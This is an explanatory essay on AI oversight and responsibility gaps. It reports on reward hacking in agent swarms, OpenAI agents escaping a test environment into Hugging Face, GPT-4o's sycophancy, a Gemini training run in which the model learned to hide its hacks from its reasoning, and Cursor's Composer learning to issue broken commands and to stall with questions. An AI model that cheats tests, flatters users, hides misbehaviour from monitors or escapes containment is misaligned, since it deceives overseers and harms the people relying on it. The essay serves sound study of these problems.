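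An agent's instructions and the work it sees from other agents also affect whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions stated that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. The developers' reward may have created the tendency, but in these experiments the wording of the task and the other agents' work did a lot to bring it out, so this is a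 matter of direction as well as design, in the terms used earlier.

Harm outside tests is harder to count. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and seven times that number as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a test an agent quietly faked.

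Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking leads to worse behaviour. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two other models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, until they cheated reliably. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including the chess test, but the study found almost no other misconduct. The outcome may depend on details of the training, so a developer cannot safely assume either result.

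### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode.

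OpenAI trains such a model first on examples of good responses, then by reinforcement learning with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

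This can happen even though no one rewards flattery on purpose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs-up reward 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, although the primary reward still has the larger weight.

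People had several chances to stop the release. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, as could be expected, since it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward. Some expert testers who had talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over their impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

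Supervision after release worked faster. Staff watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the flattery, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could have foreseen much of this. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Even a non-expert could guess that people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. It was harder to predict how several separately tested changes would interact, and the company had only a vague worry to weigh against favourable data. But the data were favourable partly because nobody had added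 a test for a known risk, even though OpenAI was already researching related problems. Even on the stricter view of foresight described earlier, which requires someone to have expected this kind of harm, OpenAI had the kind of harm in mind but failed to check whether this update would cause it.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which is unusually frank, but no outsider could check it against the training records. What a company knew before release also matters in lawsuits over chatbot design.

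OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It did not promise to stop using user feedback, and it still said that a thumbs-down is usually a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers read a model's written reasoning, or have another program read it, to catch misbehaviour. In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning during one training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

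The run was small and was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The second figure alone might have suggested that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

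This can happen because the update rule makes whatever came before a penalty less likely. If the penalty depends on what the reasoning reveals, a model can avoid it by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and leaving out a few words may be the smaller change. Both avoid the penalty, so one scores higher only if another part of the reward distinguishes between them. Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. However, both runs were small, and larger models might react more or less strongly.

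The effect was foreseeable. Hu and colleagues cite work from March 2025 on how a penalty based on a monitor's verdicts can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Google gave its own results as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, so it understood the risk. But it did not know, at least at first, that the penalty was reaching the reasoning in this run.

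That puts Google in a position like John's at the treadmill button, where his excuse depended on whether he should have known better. Whether Google should have known better would depend on how the penalty came to affect the reasoning, and on whether a routine check of what each reward took as input would have revealed it. A company that knows a connection is dangerous has good reason to test for it. But nobody outside the company suffered any known harm, and Google looked for the effect and published it.

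The mistake also shows how a design choice can damage supervision later. A person who reads a model's reasoning for signs of cheating will find fewer of them after such training, even if the model cheats more. Hu and colleagues tried a way to use a monitor without teaching a model to evade it. When the monitor detects a hack, they confine what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the hack, and they delete those parameters after training. In their experiments this prevented hacks, including some that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

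## How much people direct and supervise systems after release

A chatbot's parameters usually don't change after training ends. When it answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, or greets someone by a name it did not have last week, the cause is usually some other change, often one a person made. This matters for responsibility because a developer can test a fixed system before releasing it, whereas tests of a system that keeps learning describe it only as it was on the day of the test.

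### How a fixed system can behave differently

A language model's output depends on its parameters and its context, the text it receives with each request. The context includes the conversation so far, any attached files and standing instructions such as a system prompt. If a user writes "call me Sam", the model can use the name while that sentence is in the context. The model doesn't have the name in a new conversation, and Microsoft researchers note that today's agents often start every interaction afresh. Products with a memory feature save notes in a file or database and add them to the context next time. Someone with access to the notes can read and delete them, but nobody can do this with a behavior that training has spread over billions of parameters.

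Context can still change behaviour a great deal. The "soul" document that gave crabby-rathbun its personality was context. An agent that rewrote such instructions every night could end up behaving very differently from the system its developer tested, even if its parameters never changed. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, which is also context.

Chance also makes a fixed model's answers vary. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so no person chooses the word. Someone does choose a setting called temperature, T, which controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the candidates are "Tuesday" at 60%, "Thursday" at 30% and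 "Friday" at 10%. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared, and after rescaling the three become 78%, 20% and 2%.

This randomness limits what developers can learn from testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 1,000 tries, a developer who asks it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. If users then ask the same model that question a million times, they will get the dangerous answer about 1,000 times.

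Larger changes come with new versions. A company trains new parameters, tests them and swaps them in, perhaps under the same product name, so users may notice only that the chatbot has become colder or more careful. Each swap is a separate human decision, with its own date and test results. A business that builds on the model can often keep using an older version for a while, so it shares the decision about when to switch.

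### Products that keep learning in use

Recommender systems, which pick the videos or products a person sees next, are the most familiar exception. Tastes and catalogues change by the hour, so a recommender has to keep learning from recent clicks to stay up to date. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, described a recommender called Monolith that sends some updated parameters to the live service about every minute. No one could review each update, but people decide what counts as success, such as a finished video or a purchase, and what the system may never show.

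Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains language models on its users' reactions. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025 how the company turns those responses into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

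0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training therefore teaches the model to suggest nothing when the programmer has less than one chance in four of accepting. The company picks the 25%, and users' reactions determine which suggestions reach it. Cursor needed between an hour and a half and two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

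By March 2026, Cursor was doing much the same with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the parameters and runs the new version through tests that people chose. If the results are good, Cursor releases that version, as often as every five hours. Composer's parameters stay fixed between releases, but a programmer who uses it all day works with several versions in turn.

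The rewards still had gaps. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Staff noticed the problem in their monitoring and changed the reward. The problem might have been hard to spot in a single conversation, where stopping to ask looks like sensible caution.

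In robots, adapting is easy to confuse with learning. A walking robot that changes its gait on sand may have a fixed network that takes recent sensor readings as input, so it responds to soft ground much as a chatbot responds to its context. Developers update other robots' parameters using data from their work. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described training robots on their own attempts at jobs such as making espresso, together with corrections from people who took over by remote control when something went wrong. By correcting the robots, these supervisors also produced training data for the next version.

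These products come closest to the learning lift that Matthias imagined. Most agents that now write code and send messages have fixed parameters while they work, so it is more useful to know how much people instruct, check and stop them.

### One coding task from start to finish

Coding agents leave the best records of how much people direct and supervise AI systems after release. Suppose Priya works for an online shop whose customers have discovered that they can use a discount code twice. She gives the problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

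Other people have made many decisions before she types anything. Anthropic designed the system by training the model and choosing the product's defaults, including when the agent has to ask for approval. The shop has added its own directions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases*, a team that runs a payments service can attach instructions to that part of the code, and the agent loads them only when it works there. The shop's payments team has written an instruction that the agent must never alter past orders.

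Priya asks the agent, in one sentence, to stop customers from reusing codes and to add a test. This is direction too, though it leaves the agent to decide almost everything, including which files to change. The agent reads the checkout source code and proposes deleting each code from the database once someone has used it. Priya rejects the plan because the accounts department needs those records, and tells the agent to mark the codes as used instead. She supervises the agent when she checks its plan and directs it again when she changes the plan.

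The agent then searches the files, edits two of them and runs the tests. Priya's permission settings determine whether it waits for her to approve an action (manual approval) or carries on without asking (automatic approval). She can watch either way, and when she sees it rewriting the shipping calculator, which has nothing to do with discounts, she interrupts and tells it to leave that file alone.

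The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can inspect before it joins the shared code. They can also reject it, as Shambaugh did with one from crabby-rathbun. While Priya is at lunch, a test fails and an automated reviewer leaves comments. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, reports that an agent commonly handles this follow-up work on Anthropic's Claude Code team, so the pull request may have been through a round of corrections before Priya gets back.

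Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes an arrangement in which a technical lead writes a policy that sets out what the automated code reviewer should look for and which problems count as important. The reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change. A person responsible for that part of the code still has to give final approval, but may not read the change closely. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a way of working in which human reviewers mostly skim for obvious problems and poor design, and assume that someone or something else has checked that the code works.

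If Priya had accepted the plan, turned on automatic approval and gone to lunch early, the only other human acts during the task would have been her one-sentence request and the final approval. Even the final approval is optional in some places. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that for changes to Claude Code itself, a classifier reads each change and sets the number of human approvals it needs, which can be zero.

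### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) counted how often people do these things, using two sources. The first was whole Claude Code sessions, in which Anthropic could time each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. That sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, staff could not read the underlying data either, so Claude labelled it.

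The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were giving the agent more autonomy, not only that the models had improved. However, people may still be watching during a long turn, and a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time.

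People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product about ten times. If turns are independent, an experienced user has roughly a 31% chance of interrupting at least once in a four-turn session, compared with roughly 19% for a new user.

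Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten. Many interruptions gave the agent new directions, and not all were attempts to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

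A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the sampled tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The share may be lower for complex tasks partly because approving each step takes longer when there are more steps. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. For example, a program that sends customers' messages to a model for moderation fills the record with human writing, although nobody is steering the model. On the other hand, Anthropic could not see reviews that customers did later in their own systems. The sample consisted of single actions, so it gave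 more weight to agents that take many steps. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. All the data came from Anthropic's own models, which it sells, and one of those models labeled the results.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford University collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so the pattern of many short turns and a few very long ones holds outside Anthropic's own data. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

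The two studies differ on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. In the Stanford data, the agent asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Differences in users or definitions could explain this, and the Stanford sample consists of early adopters who work in public. Until the discrepancy is explained, developers should not count on an agent to ask before it makes a mistake. The Composer case also shows that an agent can learn to ask for the wrong reasons.

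Interruptions are a small part of what users do. After roughly 46% of prompts, the developers in the Stanford data pushed back once the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. That figure also depends on a language model's labels, which the researchers tested against human ones. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, so developers who wrote almost no code themselves were still checking the results and giving new instructions.

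### When approval stopped being the default

In Anthropic's February study, users had to turn on automatic approval. In August 2026, the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In October, Anthropic said it would make the same mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

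Anthropic argued that approval had become a habit. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. It would take an experiment to establish whether people notice the dangerous command among the harmless ones. But the figures show that many people had given up approving each action before the default changed.

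The change also alters what such figures mean. Users chose automatic approval in the 20% and 40% of sessions reported in the February study. Now a user who never opens the settings gets automatic checks because Anthropic made them the default, and Anthropic also decided what the classifier should block. That design decision has replaced a very large number of individual approvals by users. If the classifier lets through a command that wipes a customer's database, there may be no user approval to blame, but people can still examine the classifier, its test results and the decision to make it the default.

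### Who reviews the code

Review before release is the other main form of supervision, and agents now produce more code than people can comfortably read. Claude writes about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported in March 2026 that automated reviewers had raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%, and stressed that humans still decided whether to approve a change. By October, the Claude Code team was trying to find the least time people could spend on review without causing more incidents or reverts (changes the team later has to undo), according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*.

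The team's results look good so far. According to paddo, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. However, every automated reviewer in the process is Claude, and a different model may catch bugs that Claude misses. In 51 cases in paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug. These logs come from only one programmer, and the changes may have been the ones that most needed another look.

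Outside Anthropic, the most careful count comes from public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. They then compared agents' pull requests with people's in the projects that had both.

| Pull requests | No recorded review | Review by AI only | Some human part |
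|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects studied (33,596) | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds (9,616) | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, the same projects (5,574) | 35% | 35% | 31% |

In projects with both agent-written and human-written code, a human took a visible part about equally often whoever wrote the code. Much of the difference in the first row therefore seems to come from the projects, and that row alone doesn't show that people hardly look at agents' work. The counts also miss silent reading. Someone who studies a change for an hour and approves it without a comment is counted the same as someone who never opened it.

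The content of people's comments differed more. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were commands to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Comments that might contain an assessment of the code made up 66% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 94% on people's, although this category included remarks as brief as "thanks". *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviews of AI-written code had 11.8% more exchanges than reviews of human-written code, largely because the agents kept replying. The extra exchanges therefore don't necessarily mean that people inspected the code more closely.

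Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports a much higher rate of human review, 55.7% of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and early June 2026. It included only merged pull requests, and it counted those with a human reviewer, whereas Duma and colleagues relied on comments. The rate ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code, but the 230 pull requests were split among six products, so those differences could easily be partly due to chance.

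*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the cause may be a wider change in how people make software rather than the agents. Developers in the projects that adopted agents also began writing much longer descriptions of their changes and did somewhat more testing.

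Companies' private code is harder to study. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported in November on a survey of 377 engineers and managers. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so it had an interest in review looking like a problem.

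### What people still decide

People are giving up approval of individual actions much faster than control over what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to edit.

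Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The number was about eight when users made most of the execution decisions themselves, and about 16 when the agent made most of both the planning and execution decisions. Prompts from people who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Experts therefore seem to give fuller directions, after which the agent works longer without further instruction.

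Users show the same preference when asked for approval. They rejected only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of Claude Code's plans. A plan is short, comes before the work, and concerns something the user has an opinion about, none of which is true of a request to run one command in the middle of a long task. After an accident, investigators are likely to learn more about who decided what from the prompts, plans and instruction files than from a log of approvals, because users approve almost every request to take a single action.

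All of these session figures come from interactive use, where somebody is at least nominally present. Anthropic left out runs started by a script or another program, which it says are a substantial share of activity. An engineer may have written the instructions for such a run months earlier, and the same few lines may have started the agent thousands of times since. Those instructions still direct the agent, but nobody is waiting for it to finish or is in a position to interrupt it.

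## Whether loss of control leaves nobody responsible

Some philosophers think that when a machine does damage with nobody watching, it may not be fair to blame anyone. Matthias made the best-known argument for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004), long before today's agents. He was writing about machines that learn, and one of his examples was a lift that stranded an executive.

### Matthias's argument

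Matthias starts with ordinary objects such as candles. If someone lights a candle in the normal way and burns down their house, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. An operating manual, even an unwritten one, tells the user what a device will do. It thereby passes control from the maker to the user, and responsibility goes with it. No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour after leaving the factory. The argument can be set out in steps:

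1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action.
2. As programming methods advance, the people who make machines lose this control by stages.
3. Machines that use reinforcement learning keep learning while in use, so nobody can fully check their behaviour in advance, and some mistakes are unavoidable.
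4. Often nobody can supervise these machines either, because they act too fast or have information that their operators lack.
5. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

At the first stage, the programmer is a "coder" who writes every line and can find and correct any error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from a stored list of rules, the programmer no longer decides the order in which the program uses the rules, but can still read them. A neural network has no such list, so its makers have to test it to find out what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, the network also keeps changing after the tests. In genetic programming, a kind of simulated evolution, the machine writes the program itself. At the last stage, agents act out of their makers' sight, so a maker may learn about a fault too late to intervene.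 Matthias calls the programmer at this stage a creator of "software organisms", and much of the control has passed to the environment in which the machine learns.

As an example, Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that experiments with its walk, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Sony did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on. He doesn't think society can give up such machines, because tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for programs that people can fully check. But he thinks it would be unjust to blame people for a machine's actions when they could not control them.

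### How much of the argument still holds

Of Matthias's claims, the one about reinforcement learning is now the most out of date. Matthias thought a lift had to keep learning while in use, for example to serve a floor that was hosting a conference for a week. Most systems now trained by reinforcement learning have fixed parameters when people use them. Their developers can test the same network that customers will get, keep a copy of it, and return to an older one if it behaves badly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Most of the trial and error takes place in simulations and test environments, where mistakes don't affect real people unless the separation fails, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. ByteDance's recommender, whose parameters change every minute or so, still fits Matthias's description well. Cursor's Composer fits it less well,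 because the company tests each new version before releasing it.

In another of Matthias's examples, which is closer to today's agents, a Mars rover stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with estimates of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to plan its route. One day it drives into a hole. An agent with fixed parameters can change in much the same way by keeping notes, although people can read its notes.

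Matthias was right that makers would no longer know the rules their machines follow. DiscoRL, whose learning rule is a neural network, is a stronger example of this than those he had in 2004. But he is too quick to dismiss the control that people keep over how often a system goes wrong. In a footnote, he argues that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" does not rule out errors and so does not help settle who is responsible.

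Matthias's own medical example suggests otherwise. In it, a program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the program misses one cancer in 100 and wrongly reports cancer in one healthy patient in five. One sick patient will go home untreated, and 180 healthy people will get a frightening diagnosis. The designers cannot know which 180, but they chose a setting that would produce about that many, and they could have chosen a different one. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could. If that is true, it is a reason to think the programmer was justified in choosing this setting, but he still chose it.

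The claim about supervision needs a similar correction. Matthias counts supervision as impossible when the obstacle is economic, but a business that cannot afford a supervisor has still decided to run the machine without one. Sometimes that is a good decision. For example, in a remote area, the alternative to the cancer program may be no diagnosis. The operator of crabby-rathbun had no comparable reason for not reading the blog.

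The narrower claim that nobody could have predicted a particular act or stopped it in time is often still true, even if tests could have shown roughly how often such acts would happen. Whether this leaves nobody to blame depends on whether people are responsible only for particular acts or also for the risks they choose to take.

### Weapons that choose their targets

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI chose to bomb them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

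Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they did not predict. He compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously, and Sparrow did not foresee such a machine.

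Sparrow then adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use, that fighting a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin. The requirement allows for genuine accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

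One objection is that commanders already use weapons they cannot fully control. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. He rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, which he compares to child soldiers. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't understand enough to be responsible for what they do.

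The comparison partly works against Sparrow, because a commander who sends children into battle is plainly to blame for sending them, whatever they then do. Sparrow also never establishes how much a machine must decide for itself before its commander stops being responsible, and he admits that what it means for the weapon to have been able to choose differently remains "somewhat mysterious". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. This avoids placing all the responsibility on one officer, but Sparrow could answer that it gives many people a small share of the responsibility for a killing that none of them chose.

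Sparrow agrees that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop the requirement, because battles are getting too fast for human decisions and enemies can jam the radio link. Once one country deploys weapons that need no approval, others will have a strong reason to follow.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

People who release something they know they cannot predict may be to blame for releasing it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon that goes on to kill civilians, and to a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do. They are more hesitant about engineers, who have less say over a release. Matthias concedes in another footnote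 that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

In many real cases, people can be blamed for choosing to give up control. For example, the operator of the AI agent crabby-rathbun can be blamed for telling it not to ask before replying, even if they never foresaw its attack on Shambaugh.

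The reply is less useful when everyone has been careful. Suppose a rural clinic buys the cancer program after it does well in trials, warns patients about false alarms, and arranges a second test wherever it can. If a healthy patient still has an unnecessary operation, there may be nobody to blame for the harm.

But it is hard to see why this counts as a gap when Matthias does not count ordinary accidents as gaps. He describes a NASA technician who is steering a rover remotely from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm. In his view, nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost. If a learning machine causes harm and nobody is to blame, some further feature is needed to make that more troubling than an ordinary accident. Sparrow's example has one, because his machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, whereas a false alarm from a diagnostic program is just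 a mistake.

Another question is how much care is enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that society accepts occasional bridge collapses for which nobody is to blame, as long as engineers have taken all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless failures of AI too, provided that its makers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows, both overall and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet worked out what reasonable precautions are for AI, as engineers have for bridges. They also worry that engineers who set the standard themselves could sincerely excuse failures that the public would not, and note that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor was negligent. The law of negligence has its own test of what people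 should have foreseen.

### Gaps that people arrange

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that Matthias and Sparrow misunderstand how technology develops. She thinks they write as though each invention led automatically to the next, ending in machines that nobody can understand, when in fact researchers, funders, manufacturers, regulators and the public all influence what gets built. People might decide to use a machine that they cannot predict, but a responsibility gap would appear only if they also chose to accept that nobody answers for it.

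Johnson uses "responsibility" mainly to mean accountability, a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. Laws, professional codes and shared expectations determine who owes what to whom. Licensed engineers, for example, are legally liable for the designs they sign. Several people may each have to account for their part in an accident involving a complicated machine.

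To show that autonomy was not inevitable, Johnson cites a 2012 US Department of Defense report that favoured robots which support human decisions. Coding agents have mostly become more autonomous since then, but Anthropic's decision to make automatic approval the default partly supports her argument, because nothing about neural networks required it.

But an arrangement alone does not make blame fair. A company could write in its staff handbook that the most junior engineer answers for every failure. Everyone would then know whom to ask, but the engineer would not deserve the blame. Johnson describes several attempts to do without the control requirement. One points to strict liability, under which people sometimes have to pay for harm they could not control, and another to the professional duties of engineers. These show that societies can make someone pay or explain, but a duty to pay does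 not answer Matthias's complaint about the injustice of blame.

Competition is another difficulty for Johnson. If Sparrow is right about the arms race, each government can say it had no real choice, and a software company with rivals can say the same. Human choices would still have produced the outcome, but everyone involved would have an excuse that was at least partly true.

### Four gaps and meaningful human control

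Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has conflated several problems. Matthias's problem, which they call the culpability gap, is that there may be nobody to blame for a wrong. They think this gap existed before learning machines, because large bureaucracies and companies have long divided their work among so many people that each has an excuse. AI adds more people and more uncertainty.

Accountability can fail even when nothing has gone wrong. A doctor who relies on a neural network may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a moral accountability gap, and they use the term public accountability gap for cases where public officials cannot explain a decision to citizens. Their example is private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes made by the software some US states used for welfare benefits. The last of the four, the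 active responsibility gap, concerns duties before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine the manager of an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that any damage to users' privacy is not her concern.

A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A compensation fund would pay the patient who had an unnecessary operation, but she still would not know why it happened. Explanations of the network's diagnoses would help the doctor answer her, but an explanation given after the operation does not prove that anyone could have foreseen the mistake.

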